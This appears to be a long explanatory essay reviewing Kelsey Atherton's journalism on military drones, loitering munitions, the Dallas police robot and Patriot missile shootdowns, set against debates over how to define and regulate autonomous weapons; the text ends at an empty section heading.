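# Kelsey D. Atherton's reporting on drones, autonomous weapons and military AI

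## Atherton's career and his coverage of remotely controlled drones and robots

Kelsey D. Atherton is an American writer and editor who covered military technology for a little over ten years, much of that time for the magazine Popular Science. He wrote about drones, ground robots, nuclear weapons and the software that armies use to find targets. Many of these stories fall under the loose label "killer robots", which covers everything from a bomb-disposal robot on a cable to a weapon that selects its own targets. In most of the cases he covered, a person still controlled the machine.

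Atherton studied political science and history at Tulane University and began covering defence technology in February 2013. According to his biography at Popular Science, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and a memo on targeted killing was released during his first week. The memo, a secret Justice Department document, set out legal arguments for using drones to kill American citizens abroad who had ties to al-Qaida and posed an imminent threat, according to PBS's *Leaked Memo Justifies Killing Americans with Drones* (2013). That August, he and Daveed Gartenstein-Ross published *How we killed privacy*, an article on surveillance, in Foreign Policy.

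Atherton was a staff writer at Popular Science from October 2016 to September 2017. He was also on the staff of C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military communications, sensors and surveillance, for two years. There he reported for defence industry readers and produced a newsletter, Tomorrow Wars, in which he paid more attention to the people involved. The New York Times published his explainer on autonomous weapons in 2018. His own newsletter, Wars of Future Past, covered military robots as well as Star Wars, car bombs and new parenthood.

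Atherton's full-time reporting ended in November 2023. In July 2025, he told his subscribers in *International Policy Journaling* that he had given up a "freelance hodgepodge" of income to join the Center for International Policy, a progressive US research and advocacy group. He edits its International Policy Journal, and the center's *Who we are* page lists him as chief editor. His articles on drones and robots predate the move.

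### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A person steers a remotely controlled machine and decides when it fires. Dallas police used such a robot to kill a man in 2016, driving it to him and then setting off the bomb on its arm.

With automation, a machine carries out a set task after a person has made the key decision. Ukraine's SkyKnight drone, for example, can keep flying toward a target its pilot has picked, even if the pilot loses contact with the drone.

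An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. The US Navy's Mark 48 torpedo, in service since 1972, is only a partial example because a crew normally fires it at a submarine they have already found. According to the science fiction magazine Lightspeed, the torpedo trails a wire through which an operator can direct it past decoys. It then searches for a target with its own sonar, and if it misses, it can try again until its fuel runs out.

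The terms "remotely controlled" and "autonomous" describe individual functions better than whole machines. A robot can walk from point to point by itself while a soldier controls the gun on its back, so it helps to ask which functions the software performs.

In a late 2021 episode of the podcast Flash Forward, Atherton defined a "war robot" as a machine that, under some form of human direction, finds someone and either attacks them or directs other people to attack them. He said nobody in the military says "war robot"; they say "remotely piloted" or "unmanned". Because the definition includes human direction, it is much wider than "autonomous weapon". Atherton expected that direction to become looser. Militaries were adding autonomy to machines they already had, and he thought "remotely controlled" warfare might give way to "remotely directed" warfare in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

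### American drones

The first drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan could only conduct surveillance. Atherton said on Flash Forward that the CIA had an unarmed Predator in the air when it believed it saw Osama bin Laden, and that it armed the aircraft afterwards so as not to miss such a shot again. He recalled that the Reaper, a later drone, can stay up for about 24 hours. No pilot can stay alert that long, so crews at remote stations take turns flying it.

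Atherton's main worry about such weapons is that militaries want to do violence without risking their own people, so commanders and politicians become more likely to encourage the use of a weapon that makes the risk look lower. He granted that errors matter and that machines won't always work as intended, but he thought the deeper problem was that the whole thing is "fundamentally in service of war". By this argument, even a drone that works perfectly or has a conscientious pilot is a problem.

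Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House releases count of civilians killed in drone strikes* reported the Obama administration's tally of 473 strikes, which killed up to 2,581 members of terrorist groups as well as civilians. The official civilian count was at the low end of public estimates. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that between 380 and 801 civilians were killed in the same period. Hundreds of strikes at little risk to American crews are what we would expect if Atherton's argument is right. But to test it, we would also need to know how many of those attacks would have happened anyway, with piloted jets or commandos, which the tally can't show.

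The figures undercut the idea that a human at the controls makes a weapon safe. Lucy Suchman, a sociologist who appeared in the same episode, brought up the American drone strike in Kabul at the end of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The strike killed ten people, including seven children. According to the host, drones at that time had a human in the loop.

### Small drones, from Ramadi to Ukraine

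Atherton also covered the cheaper drones used by armed groups. In February 2016, field investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, entered an abandoned Islamic State (ISIS) workshop in the Iraqi city of Ramadi. Atherton interviewed one of them for *What We Know About ISIS's Scratch-built Drones* in Popular Science. The team had found plywood fuselages, styrofoam wings, a gyroscope from a Turkish distributor and a disassembled shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The investigator thought ISIS had been trying to get a warhead from the missile that was light enough for a drone to carry. The team found no controllers, cameras or engines, so it was unclear how ISIS flew the drones, but the investigator thought any camera that could send video back to a pilot would be good enough for aiming.

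Building from scratch made some sense at the time, because a shop-bought quadcopter flew for about 20 minutes at most, and less with a load. But a couple of months later ISIS was using shop-bought models as well. In *ISIS is dropping bombs with drones in Iraq* (Popular Science, January 2017), Atherton described commercial drones that Iraqi forces had captured near the front in Mosul, each adapted to carry a grenade-sized bomb. An American colonel, Brett Sylvia, had told Military Times that the drones dropped their munitions "in a somewhat imprecise manner".

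Atherton wasn't very impressed by the bombing. The American advisers already had jamming guns that could probably bring these models down, and a small drone can lift a few pounds of explosive at most, while a car bomb carries thousands. He suggested that it was deadlier to use a drone's camera to guide a car bomb to where it would do the most harm.

That ranking was sensible for an insurgent group with a supply of car bombs, but it has proved less accurate as a guide to what small drones could do in a larger war. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reported that both armies in Ukraine now use consumer quadcopters extensively as light bombers. A 3D-printed harness holds the bomb. When the operator switches on the drone's external light, a sensor on the harness detects it and releases the bomb. Only the operator, watching a screen, selects the target.

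Bigger bombers have followed. Euromaidan Press' *FPV drones get all the attention* (2026) credited Ukraine's reusable heavy bomber drones with "the real killing", ahead of the better-known first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target by video. One advantage is that a bomber can stay and look at the damage, whereas an FPV drone's camera is destroyed in the explosion. This supports Atherton's view that the camera was valuable, though he underrated the bombs.

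He had seen more of this by August 2023, when he wrote Popular Science's *Ukraine claims it built a battle drone called SkyKnight*. The SkyKnight has four arms with two rotors on each, and it carries a 2.5 kg bomb, three to five times the weight of a hand grenade. Ukraine's defence ministry said that a pilot who knew the common Chinese DJI or Autel drones could learn to fly it in about a week. DJI had officially stopped selling to both countries, which made a home-built machine more attractive. Atherton's point was about infantry: a flying camera with a bomb attached makes soldiers deadly at a greater range. (He was less clear on whether the SkyKnight drops its bomb or crashes with it. He compared it to quadcopter bombers and then wrote of "self-detonating drone weapons".)

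The ministry also boasted of an automatic flight mode that keeps the drone flying toward its target after the link fails. Atherton gave it a single sentence, but it matters more to the argument about autonomy than anything else in the announcement. Jamming is the standard defence against remotely controlled drones, and it is less effective when a drone can fly the last stretch without its pilot, although the pilot has still chosen the target.

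Since then the software has spread. Rubryka's *Ukraine unveils a SkyKnight 2 combat drone with AI core* covered the successor model, and DroneXL's *33,000 AI Drone Kits Supercharge Ukraine's Battlefield Edge* (2025) reported, citing Forbes, that a $50 million deal between the Pentagon and the company Auterion would send Ukraine 33,000 of its Skynode-S kits. The label "AI" can cover both automation and autonomous weapons, which could look identical from the outside. A kit that holds a drone on course to a target the pilot has marked is automation, but if the kit picks the target, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

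### The Dallas police robot

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers during a protest in Dallas. Police cornered a suspect in a parking garage, exchanged fire with him, and then killed him with an explosive carried on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. This was possibly the first time American police had killed anyone with a robot. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* quoted the police chief, David Brown, as saying that other options "would have exposed our officers to great danger".

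In *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?*, published in Popular Science, Atherton considered whether police had set a precedent by using a robot to deliver a bomb. The robot was a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, which an operator drives by fibre-optic cable, wire or radio while watching through its camera. It "isn't an autonomous machine", he wrote, only an unusual way to deliver a bomb. American soldiers in Iraq had already done something similar with a robot that cost $8,000, compared with about $200,000 for the Andros. The use of an explosive struck him as new, because police have many lethal weapons but do not normally have bombs meant to kill people.

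Atherton used the history of police helicopters to guess what might follow the use of an armed robot in Dallas. New York police got their first helicopter in 1948, and other departments followed, mostly for patrol and surveillance. In 1985, Philadelphia police dropped two small bombs from a helicopter on the house of the radical group MOVE, and the fire destroyed 65 other houses. Police departments kept using helicopters but did not adopt bombing. Atherton thought the use of an armed robot in Dallas might likewise remain a one-off, or such robots might become standard equipment, as SWAT teams became standard after sniper attacks on police.

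The helicopter comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Philadelphia bombing was a catastrophe that gave every other department a reason not to copy it. The Dallas bomb killed only the man it was meant for, and New York's police commissioner said he had no problem with how Dallas had used it, which makes it more tempting to repeat. Brown's justification also closely resembles the reasoning that Atherton would warn about five years later, that the robot made violence less risky for the people doing it. In Dallas, though, the alternative was to send officers toward an armed man who had already been shooting at them, so Brown's justification was stronger than most.

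The experts in Scientific American's *Are Robots Still Just "Tools" When They Are Used to Kill?* said that using the robot was neither new nor sinister. Atherton would have agreed about the robot, but he objected to the bomb, and calling the robot a tool does not address that objection.

### The robot dog with a rifle

In October 2021, Ghost Robotics brought a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back to the US Army's main trade show in Washington. Until then, the robots had done jobs such as guarding an Air Force base. SWORD International, a Nevada firm, made the gun and said it could fire precisely at more than 3,900 feet.

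In Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*, Atherton wrote that scouting is a great task to automate, because steering a robot by hand occupies a soldier, while a supervisor can simply check what an autonomous robot sends back. But adding a gun, he wrote, "almost certainly requires bringing the human operator back into direct control" to aim and authorise shots. Direct control also brings back the radio link, which an enemy can jam or feed with false information. Atherton didn't know how much control a human would really have. He found a robotic sniper rifle piloted by humans unsettling, and one without a human pilot worse.

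Ghost Robotics replied within days that both the weapon and the robot were manually operated, and that the robot was autonomous only in avoiding obstacles and walking between waypoints. This matches Atherton's division of tasks between operator and machine, though it is the manufacturer's own account of a display model. Futurism later reported that the US Army was testing robot dogs with "AI-powered rifles" in the Middle East. If the AI does the aiming, the operator keeps only one of the two tasks Atherton had assigned to them, the decision to shoot.

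### Are killer robots already here?

When Vice once introduced Atherton as a guest, it claimed that killer robots "have been here a long time". The examples are of the kind he covered: an aerial drone from more than a century ago, the police robot that killed a suspect, and Dutch ground robots with machine guns. Mike Ryder similarly argued in 2019, in The Conversation's *Killer robots already exist and they've been here a very long time*, that Predator and Reaper drones are only the latest in a line of developments going back decades.

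This claim is plainly correct about remotely controlled weapons, but the examples don't establish it for autonomous ones, because none of these machines chose a victim. A human operator drove the Dallas robot, and the early drones flew a preset course or obeyed radio commands.

"A long time" would be better supported by machines like the Mark 48 torpedo, or by defensive systems that detect and intercept incoming missiles. These are old and do part of the target selection themselves, but they are designed to hit submarines and missiles. Ryan Jenkins, the philosopher who defined the term on Flash Forward, reserved "autonomous weapon" for systems that select and engage human targets without direct human oversight, and by that standard the record is much shorter. The political scientist Michael C. Horowitz (2016) wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that autonomous weapons "do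 not generally exist today", when American drones had been killing people for well over a decade. Even an article in The Nation (2024) that expressed strong concern about where things were heading described the early "killer robots" of Ukraine and Gaza as largely under human control. The disputed exceptions are loitering munitions such as the Turkish Kargu-2.

Ryder got around the distinction by arguing that the human supervising such a machine is a kind of "ethical cover" for an act that is already almost wholly mechanical, so it hardly matters whether the human is there. This may be true of a bored operator who approves every suggestion on the screen, but it is a poor description of Dallas, where police negotiated with the suspect, decided to kill him and announced afterwards that they had.

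Remotely controlled weapons also differ from autonomous ones in who can be held responsible for a mistake, and this distinguishes them better than the age of the technology does. New Lines Magazine's *The Wars Over the Horizon*, which presents a November 2021 interview with Atherton, opens with an unattributed remark that an army can put a teenage soldier on trial for an error, but it is "very hard to court-martial an algorithm". A remotely controlled strike involves a crew and someone who gave the order, and a court could in principle call all of them.

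## Loitering munitions and the question of what counts as an autonomous weapon

Atherton's *Are Killer Robots the Future of War?*, published in The New York Times in November 2018, opens with an imagined accident. Estonian and Russian soldiers are patrolling their border in the snow. Each side has a tracked robot with a machine gun and an optical system that can identify threats. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classifies the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots are firing at people. The shooting leaves a dozen soldiers dead or injured, though nobody on either side decided to start a fight.

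The robots were only partly imaginary, because an Estonian company, Milrem Robotics, had built a small tracked vehicle called THeMIS, which can carry a machine-gun turret and has software for following a person or an object. A human controlled it, and Milrem insisted that one always would. Atherton thought the components already existed for a robot that could find and target people by itself.

The imagined clash escalates because two machines react to each other faster than anyone can stop them. Atherton compared this to a pair of booksellers' algorithms that pushed a $70 biology textbook to $23 million on Amazon in 2011, though a bookseller can correct a price the next morning. The scenario also depends on both armies having let their robots return fire without human approval. In 2018 it was hard to say how close any army was to doing that, partly because people meant different things by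 "autonomous weapon".

### Three ways to draw the line

Atherton wrote that humans had always made the decision to use a lethal weapon against combatants. That was too strong, because the same article describes machines that had been making part of that decision for decades.

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire naval gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. Aegis links sensors on ships and aircraft to shipboard missiles. American planners developed both because the Soviet navy intended to overwhelm its enemies with as many as 60 cruise missiles at a time, and no crew could decide quickly enough which to shoot first. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, told Atherton that Aegis has a "totally automatic setting" in which a human pushes a button and the machine makes all the decisions after that. The Army's C-RAM, a version of the Phalanx that protects bases from rockets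 and mortars, fires at each threat only after an operator presses a button.

Work used "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that makes every choice about its targets by itself after a person launches it. He was not referring to loitering munitions. His example was a weapon that surveys a battlefield and picks out one tank because it has calculated that the commander is probably inside.

The Pentagon's definition is much wider. Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, including weapons that an operator watches and can override. Aegis on its automatic setting meets this definition but not Work's, because its designers decided in advance what kinds of target it may shoot at. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use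 of force", and a commander could exercise that judgment before launch. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted humans to control both the identification and selection of a target and the use of force against it. She was flexible about whether to call this control "meaningful", "appropriate" or something else. An operator who approves whatever the software has found controls the use of force but has little control over how the target is identified and selected.

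Wareham's two steps are useful for judging CODE, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. CODE's drones were meant to work as a team where an enemy had cut off GPS and satellite communications, while one person supervised the group and could step in. The programme manager compared them to wolves hunting in a pack. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, told Atherton that CODE "is not intended to create autonomous weapons". He also explained that its targets move, so nobody can give the drones coordinates in advance and they have to search an area themselves. The drones therefore do much of the first step. The supervisor can still check each target they find, but only while the link works, and CODE was designed for places where links fail.

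### Weapons that hunt radars

The 2018 article had only one paragraph on loitering munitions. Atherton wrote about them again in 2021 in *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

Atherton traced loitering munitions to the contest between jets and radar. Jets flew too high and too fast for the anti-aircraft guns of the Second World War, but missiles paired with radar stations could reach them, and the United States lost more than 200 aircraft to such missiles in Vietnam. One American answer was the "Wild Weasel" flight, in which a lead aircraft baited a missile battery so that the others could find and attack it. Loitering munitions, which arrived in the 1980s, can both find and destroy a target without risking a pilot.

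Atherton showed what sets loitering munitions apart by comparing two weapons that attack anti-aircraft missile sites. The HARM, a homing missile, has a range of about 55 miles and about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation. The Israeli Harpy can search for 2.5 hours, over thirty times as long, and cover more than 300 miles.

The extra time changes what the person launching the weapon needs to know. A pilot firing a missile that flies for only a few minutes needs good reason to believe that there is a radar in a particular place, so the pilot has more or less picked the target. A Harpy's crew can send it to an area where there may be several radars or none, and the weapon selects which one to hit. This seems to me Atherton's clearest account of the difference, but it makes for an awkward definition because no particular number of minutes turns a homing missile into an autonomous weapon.

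Atherton was less careful when he called loitering munitions as a category "autonomous missiles." The word "loitering" describes only how a weapon flies, and these weapons differ in who picks the target. The Harpy selects its own, but a soldier selects the target for the Switchblade, which is one of Atherton's own examples. American troops use the Switchblade for flights of about 15 minutes and can guide it by video.

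### How good is the comparison with mines?

Atherton suggested thinking of a loitering munition as an airborne mine. In both cases, someone deploys an explosive and leaves it to respond to whatever its sensors can detect. The comparison corrects his 2018 claim about human decisions, since a soldier who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it. It also brings in a legal precedent, the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which most countries have joined. Atherton wrote that these mines were banned because they can't tell civilians from combatants and can persist for decades after a war.

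The second reason hardly applies to loitering munitions, which, apart from duds, don't remain deadly for generations. A Harpy's search ends after two and a half hours, and the later Harop can fly for up to six. Some models can land inert and fly again, but only after someone refuels them.

Loitering munitions are harder to avoid than landmines because they fly. An army can fence off a minefield and put up signs so that people know to walk around it, but nobody can fence off the whole area that a Harpy can reach. A loitering munition also searches for targets instead of waiting for a victim to come to it, as a mine does.

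Image recognition weakens the other half of the comparison. Atherton wrote that an algorithm that turns sensor data into attacks risks hitting the wrong target "in much the same way" as a pressure mine that can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. I think they fail differently, because the mine will fail every time a farmer steps on it, while a camera with decent software can tell a tank from a tractor most of the time. The argument is then about how often the software fails, in what weather, and how easily an enemy can fool it. A weapon like that could be far better than a mine, though its mistakes are harder to foresee.

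What the sensor is meant to detect also matters. A missile battery's radar can be identified by its signal, and few civilians operate anything similar. People are much harder to identify. A soldier trying to surrender may look a lot like one who is not, and a farmer may own a rifle. So although the Harpy, with its single simple trigger, works more like a mine than any other loitering munition does, it has the least of what makes landmines objectionable.

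### From Nagorno-Karabakh to Libya

Atherton's main concern in the essay was the shift from targeting radars to targeting people. His example of the older use was the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Both sides used loitering munitions, and Azerbaijan's were especially effective against Armenia's ageing air defences. With those gone, its other aircraft could attack tanks and heavy equipment at little risk. Atherton concluded that a country unable to afford stealth aircraft can get some of the same benefit from expendable drones.

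That lesson is sound, but the war is weaker evidence about autonomy. Munitions steered by an operator destroy missile launchers just as well as those that find their own targets, and Atherton didn't separate the two.

His example of the newer use came from Libya, where drones attacked a convoy of Khalifa Haftar's forces in March 2020. Haftar was a commander fighting the government in Tripoli. The drones may have included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. A United Nations panel of experts reported a year later that retreating forces had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel added that these systems had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

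The panel never quite wrote that a robot had killed someone on its own initiative, although many news stories took it to mean that. It described what the weapon could do and who came under attack, but did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating by itself. The "or" in its sentence leaves open which machines carried out the attacks, and "remotely engaged" could easily describe a drone with a pilot.

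Atherton was more careful than most, writing that it was hard to say definitively whether a robot in Libya had "made the call to actually kill people". A few lines earlier, though, he had leaned toward saying it had, writing that a drone had been used to hunt a human target for what "might have been the first time". He was right to leave the question open, given the evidence, and he thought it didn't affect his larger point that the technology was spreading whether or not Libya was the first case.

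### Why not just require approval?

The obvious remedy is to require a soldier to approve each target. Atherton took this option, along with a moratorium or limits on use, from a report by the UN's disarmament research institute. He called it as much a technical hurdle as a tactical one. Approval requires a working communications link, but a weapon that searches by itself is most useful where an enemy has jammed communications or GPS, so requiring approval there would remove the army's main reason for buying it.

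This argument is strong for weapons that have to search for a target, but much weaker where a person can see the target before the jamming starts. The SkyKnight's pilot has already approved the target when the link fails. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, though the cable limits where they can go. A rule requiring human approval would still allow both kinds of drone, and would mainly stop an army from sending a weapon after a target nobody has yet found.

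Atherton thought a complete ban on loitering munitions was unlikely because so many countries already owned them, but that states might limit them to their original job of attacking air defences. He gave this idea only half a sentence, and it deserved more. Such a rule would still allow a Harpy to select radars to attack on its own, but would ban weapons that select people in the same way. It would have covered the two attacks in Ukraine that now come up most often in this debate.

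### Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

The first took place in 2024 near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, but became widely known only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal, it was a one-off test in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reported that people then flew piloted drones over the area to check the results and concluded that the dead and destroyed included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

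If this is accurate, it is a much clearer case than Libya. But the deaths were inferred from what was on the ground afterwards, and the account comes from a man who builds drones and thinks Ukraine should relax its ban on full autonomy at the final stage of an attack. Some writers call the ten drones a swarm, but CODE's designers had in mind drones that coordinate with each other, not just drones launched together.

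The second attack left physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone resembling a model aeroplane came down near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Andrew E. Kramer reported the case for The New York Times that August. Investigators had examined the wreckage of this drone and others of its type, called Molniya. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarised their finding that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. A pilot therefore couldn't control them remotely, and there was no control link for an enemy to jam.

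According to The Insider, the operators still chose that gas station and sent the drone there, and it selected its target by itself only on the final stretch. Its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it never reached them because it failed to get around a building.

The drone met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the three people died because its navigation failed on the way to something else, not because it selected them as targets. The attack resembles the use of a Harpy, in that people chose the area and the type of target and left the machine to find an example. It is much worse because the area was a gas station in a city. Bakhmut comes closer to Work's narrow definition, since the drones had an area and apparently no list of targets.

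In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argued that the case exposes a gap in the law. He wrote that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", whereas international criminal law generally looks for intent tied to a particular attack. He also reported the opposing view, that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does. I find that view more persuasive than he does in the Zaporizhzhia case. Somebody chose to send an explosive to a gas station where civilians were likely to be, with no way to recall it, and a court could judge that choice without knowing anything about the software. The gap he describes is easier to see with a weapon that searches a large area for hours, when nobody knew at launch what it would find.

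In 2018 Work told Atherton that the United States might one day face an opponent "less worried about delegating lethal authority to a machine", but that this was "a long way off". The Bakhmut test came about six years later, and the Russian attack came less than eight years later. Ruberry reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that experts believed the attack caused the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Work also seems to have been wrong about who would go first, since a country the United States was arming carried out the earlier test.

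In fairness to him, neither weapon did anything as difficult as working out which tank held the commander, and even campaigners say that such attacks have so far happened only in select instances. But his example made autonomy sound like a problem limited to very sophisticated machines, and the Zaporizhzhia drone was a cheap airframe with an Nvidia minicomputer that isn't sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. A 2015 open letter that Atherton quoted, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and more than 1,000 researchers, made a better forecast when it warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs" of the future.

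### The rules since 2018

Work had also said there was "a lot of time" to make sure humans could still control all the weapons, but governments have done little with that time.

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, keeping the broad definition and the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. The revision added a working group to advise on proposed weapons and a requirement that weapons using AI follow the department's ethical principles for AI. It still didn't require a person to approve each attack. The argument over terms has continued. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wrote that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and proposed updating the existing definitions.

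Meanwhile, the department is reorganising around the term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had a timetable for it.

International talks have moved more slowly. When Atherton wrote his article in 2018, a UN working group had just agreed on principles for autonomous weapons. The main one was that humans remain responsible for a weapon throughout its life. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that also covers booby traps and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block an agreement.

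In November 2026 its members met in Geneva for a review conference, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, suggested that a large majority of members agreed.

They didn't get it. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text became weaker in closed session on the last night. A plan for a binding "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions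 and restrictions were gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his headline blames Russia and the United States. His details support the charge against Russia better than the one against the United States, which he describes as helping to weaken earlier drafts. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty.

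Løvold concluded that states wanting legal limits would have to pursue them elsewhere. The precedent is the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. A CCW review conference in the mid-1990s tightened the rules on mines but failed to ban anti-personnel ones, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate without the consensus rule, and they signed the treaty in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, have since left, citing the threat from Moscow.

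## The Patriot shootdowns and how automated weapons go wrong

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer, and fires interceptors to destroy hostile aircraft and missiles. In early April another Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

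Atherton discussed both cases in a 2022 essay for Brookings, *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A year earlier he had written about loitering munitions, where the worry was that no person chose the target. The Patriot shootdowns happened even though the system had a crew. He argued that automation removes some human mistakes and introduces new ones, and that anyone buying these weapons needs to understand how they will fail.

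### Why the crew fired on the Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, partly because of the jet's flight profile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

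A friend-or-foe signal should have prevented the mistake. A battery sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted system before take-off, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. They suspected a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but these weren't loaded into the battery's system.

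Missing communications equipment may have been the reason. The battery's own set was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace that would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got no reply to their query, and had about a minute to decide. The rules let them fire in self-defence. The Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

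Atherton covers most of this and sensibly warns against looking only at the automation. But he also writes that automation was "likely sufficient on its own to cause the tragedy", which goes beyond the inquiry's findings. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors and concluded that a working encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. One of the factors, "autonomous Patriot battery operation", is easy to misread in an essay about autonomous weapons. It means that a battery was working apart from its headquarters, and the crew still launched the missile.

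### Who approved the shot at the F/A-18?

Atherton's account of the Navy jet shootdown relied on Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, who described the case in *AI Safety* (2019). In Lewis's account, the Patriot misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him."

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later study of its crews, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was lost, batteries put their launchers on standby so commanders could take a second look before any shot, but left the computer in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare.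 Because the computer was still in automatic mode, a launcher fired by itself once it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

These accounts disagree about what the people did. Lewis describes an operator approving a bad recommendation, while Hawley says nobody knowingly approved an attack. Hawley's account is more detailed, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents in the Texas National Security Review, also attributes the phantom track to Patriot radars working close together. The disagreement affects the remedy, because a more sceptical operator might have prevented the accident Lewis describes, while Hawley's account points to a need for controls that don't turn an order to get ready into an order to fire.

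### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Atherton quotes the board's ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, but doesn't work out how it affects how far an alarm can be trusted.

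To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose the system detects every missile and misreads only one sortie in 1,000 as a missile. Over the 30 days it produces 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms are wrong. If it misreads one sortie in 10,000, it produces about 4 false alarms, and 31% of its alarms are wrong. For most of its alarms to be right, the system has to misread fewer than one sortie in about 4,600.

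If the error rate is again one in 1,000 but Iraq fires 900 missiles, the 41 false alarms are only about 4% of all alarms. Trusting the machine is then reasonable, especially since no crew could check 900 missiles by hand. The machine is equally accurate in both wars, but the Army had trained its crews for the one with many missiles.

Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is lower than either invented error rate. But those two shootdowns were among the Patriot's 11 engagements. There were probably many more false alarms than shootdowns. According to *Machine Failing*, pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often. One F-16 pilot responded to a lock-on by firing a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

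Counting by sortie is also a simplification, because several batteries could observe the same flight. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board thought they could have made millions of such observations, enough for even a very rare failure to kill someone.

### Why people make poor supervisors

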